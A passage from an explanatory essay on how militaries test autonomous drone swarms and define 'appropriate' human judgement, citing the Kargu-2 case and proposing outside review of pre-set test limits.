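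Testing a weapon against ethical principles need not conflict with making it militarily useful. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good tests help operators learn a system's strengths and limits. This is often true of swarms, since a commander has as much reason as a lawyer to learn how forty drones behave after fifteen have been shot down. It is less true of tests for rare mistakes, such as attacking a tractor, which could delay a weapon without making it better at destroying guns.

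### Who decides what is "appropriate"

The American texts call for "appropriate" judgement and "sufficient" confidence, and the military that wants the swarm decides what these words mean. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the new directive without clarifying the phrase, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint.

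Such words can reasonably be defended on the grounds that no fixed rule suits every situation. A rule that an operator must study each target for twenty seconds, for example, would be too strict for a ship under missile attack and too lax for a strike beside a school. But a military could define the standard and still keep it flexible by setting one minimum time for ships and another for villages.

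The phrase "sufficient confidence" sets no threshold. After 30 missions without a shared fault, testers can be 95% confident only that such a fault occurs in fewer than about one mission in ten, and it takes 300 to lower that limit to one in a hundred. An army could call either result sufficient, and the first would cost a tenth as much to obtain.

Bode worries that military practice will settle what "appropriate" means before anyone debates it. She examined weapons that armies already use, beginning with air defence systems, which at least 89 states operate. Their designers gave operators a smaller and more complicated role, and an operator may have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. As states kept using these systems, this reduced role came to seem acceptable. If armies regularly let one person approve forty strikes by a swarm in a minute, that could come to seem appropriate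 too.

It can also be hard for outsiders to learn what militaries do in practice. A UN panel reported that in 2020, forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used an armed drone, the Kargu-2, to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, but it had earlier advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes". Similarly, the evidence that a human approves each strike by Ukraine's small swarms comes mainly from the company that sells the software.

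An army could make its claims more credible to outsiders by setting limits before the tests and letting people outside the project check the results. For the forty drones, it might accept no more than one wrong strike in 300 missions and require every drone to stop firing within ten seconds of losing contact. It could show these limits to a body such as GAO without publishing the swarm's weaknesses. If the swarm then failed to meet a limit, officials could still decide to use it, but they would have to change a limit that the outside body had already seen.
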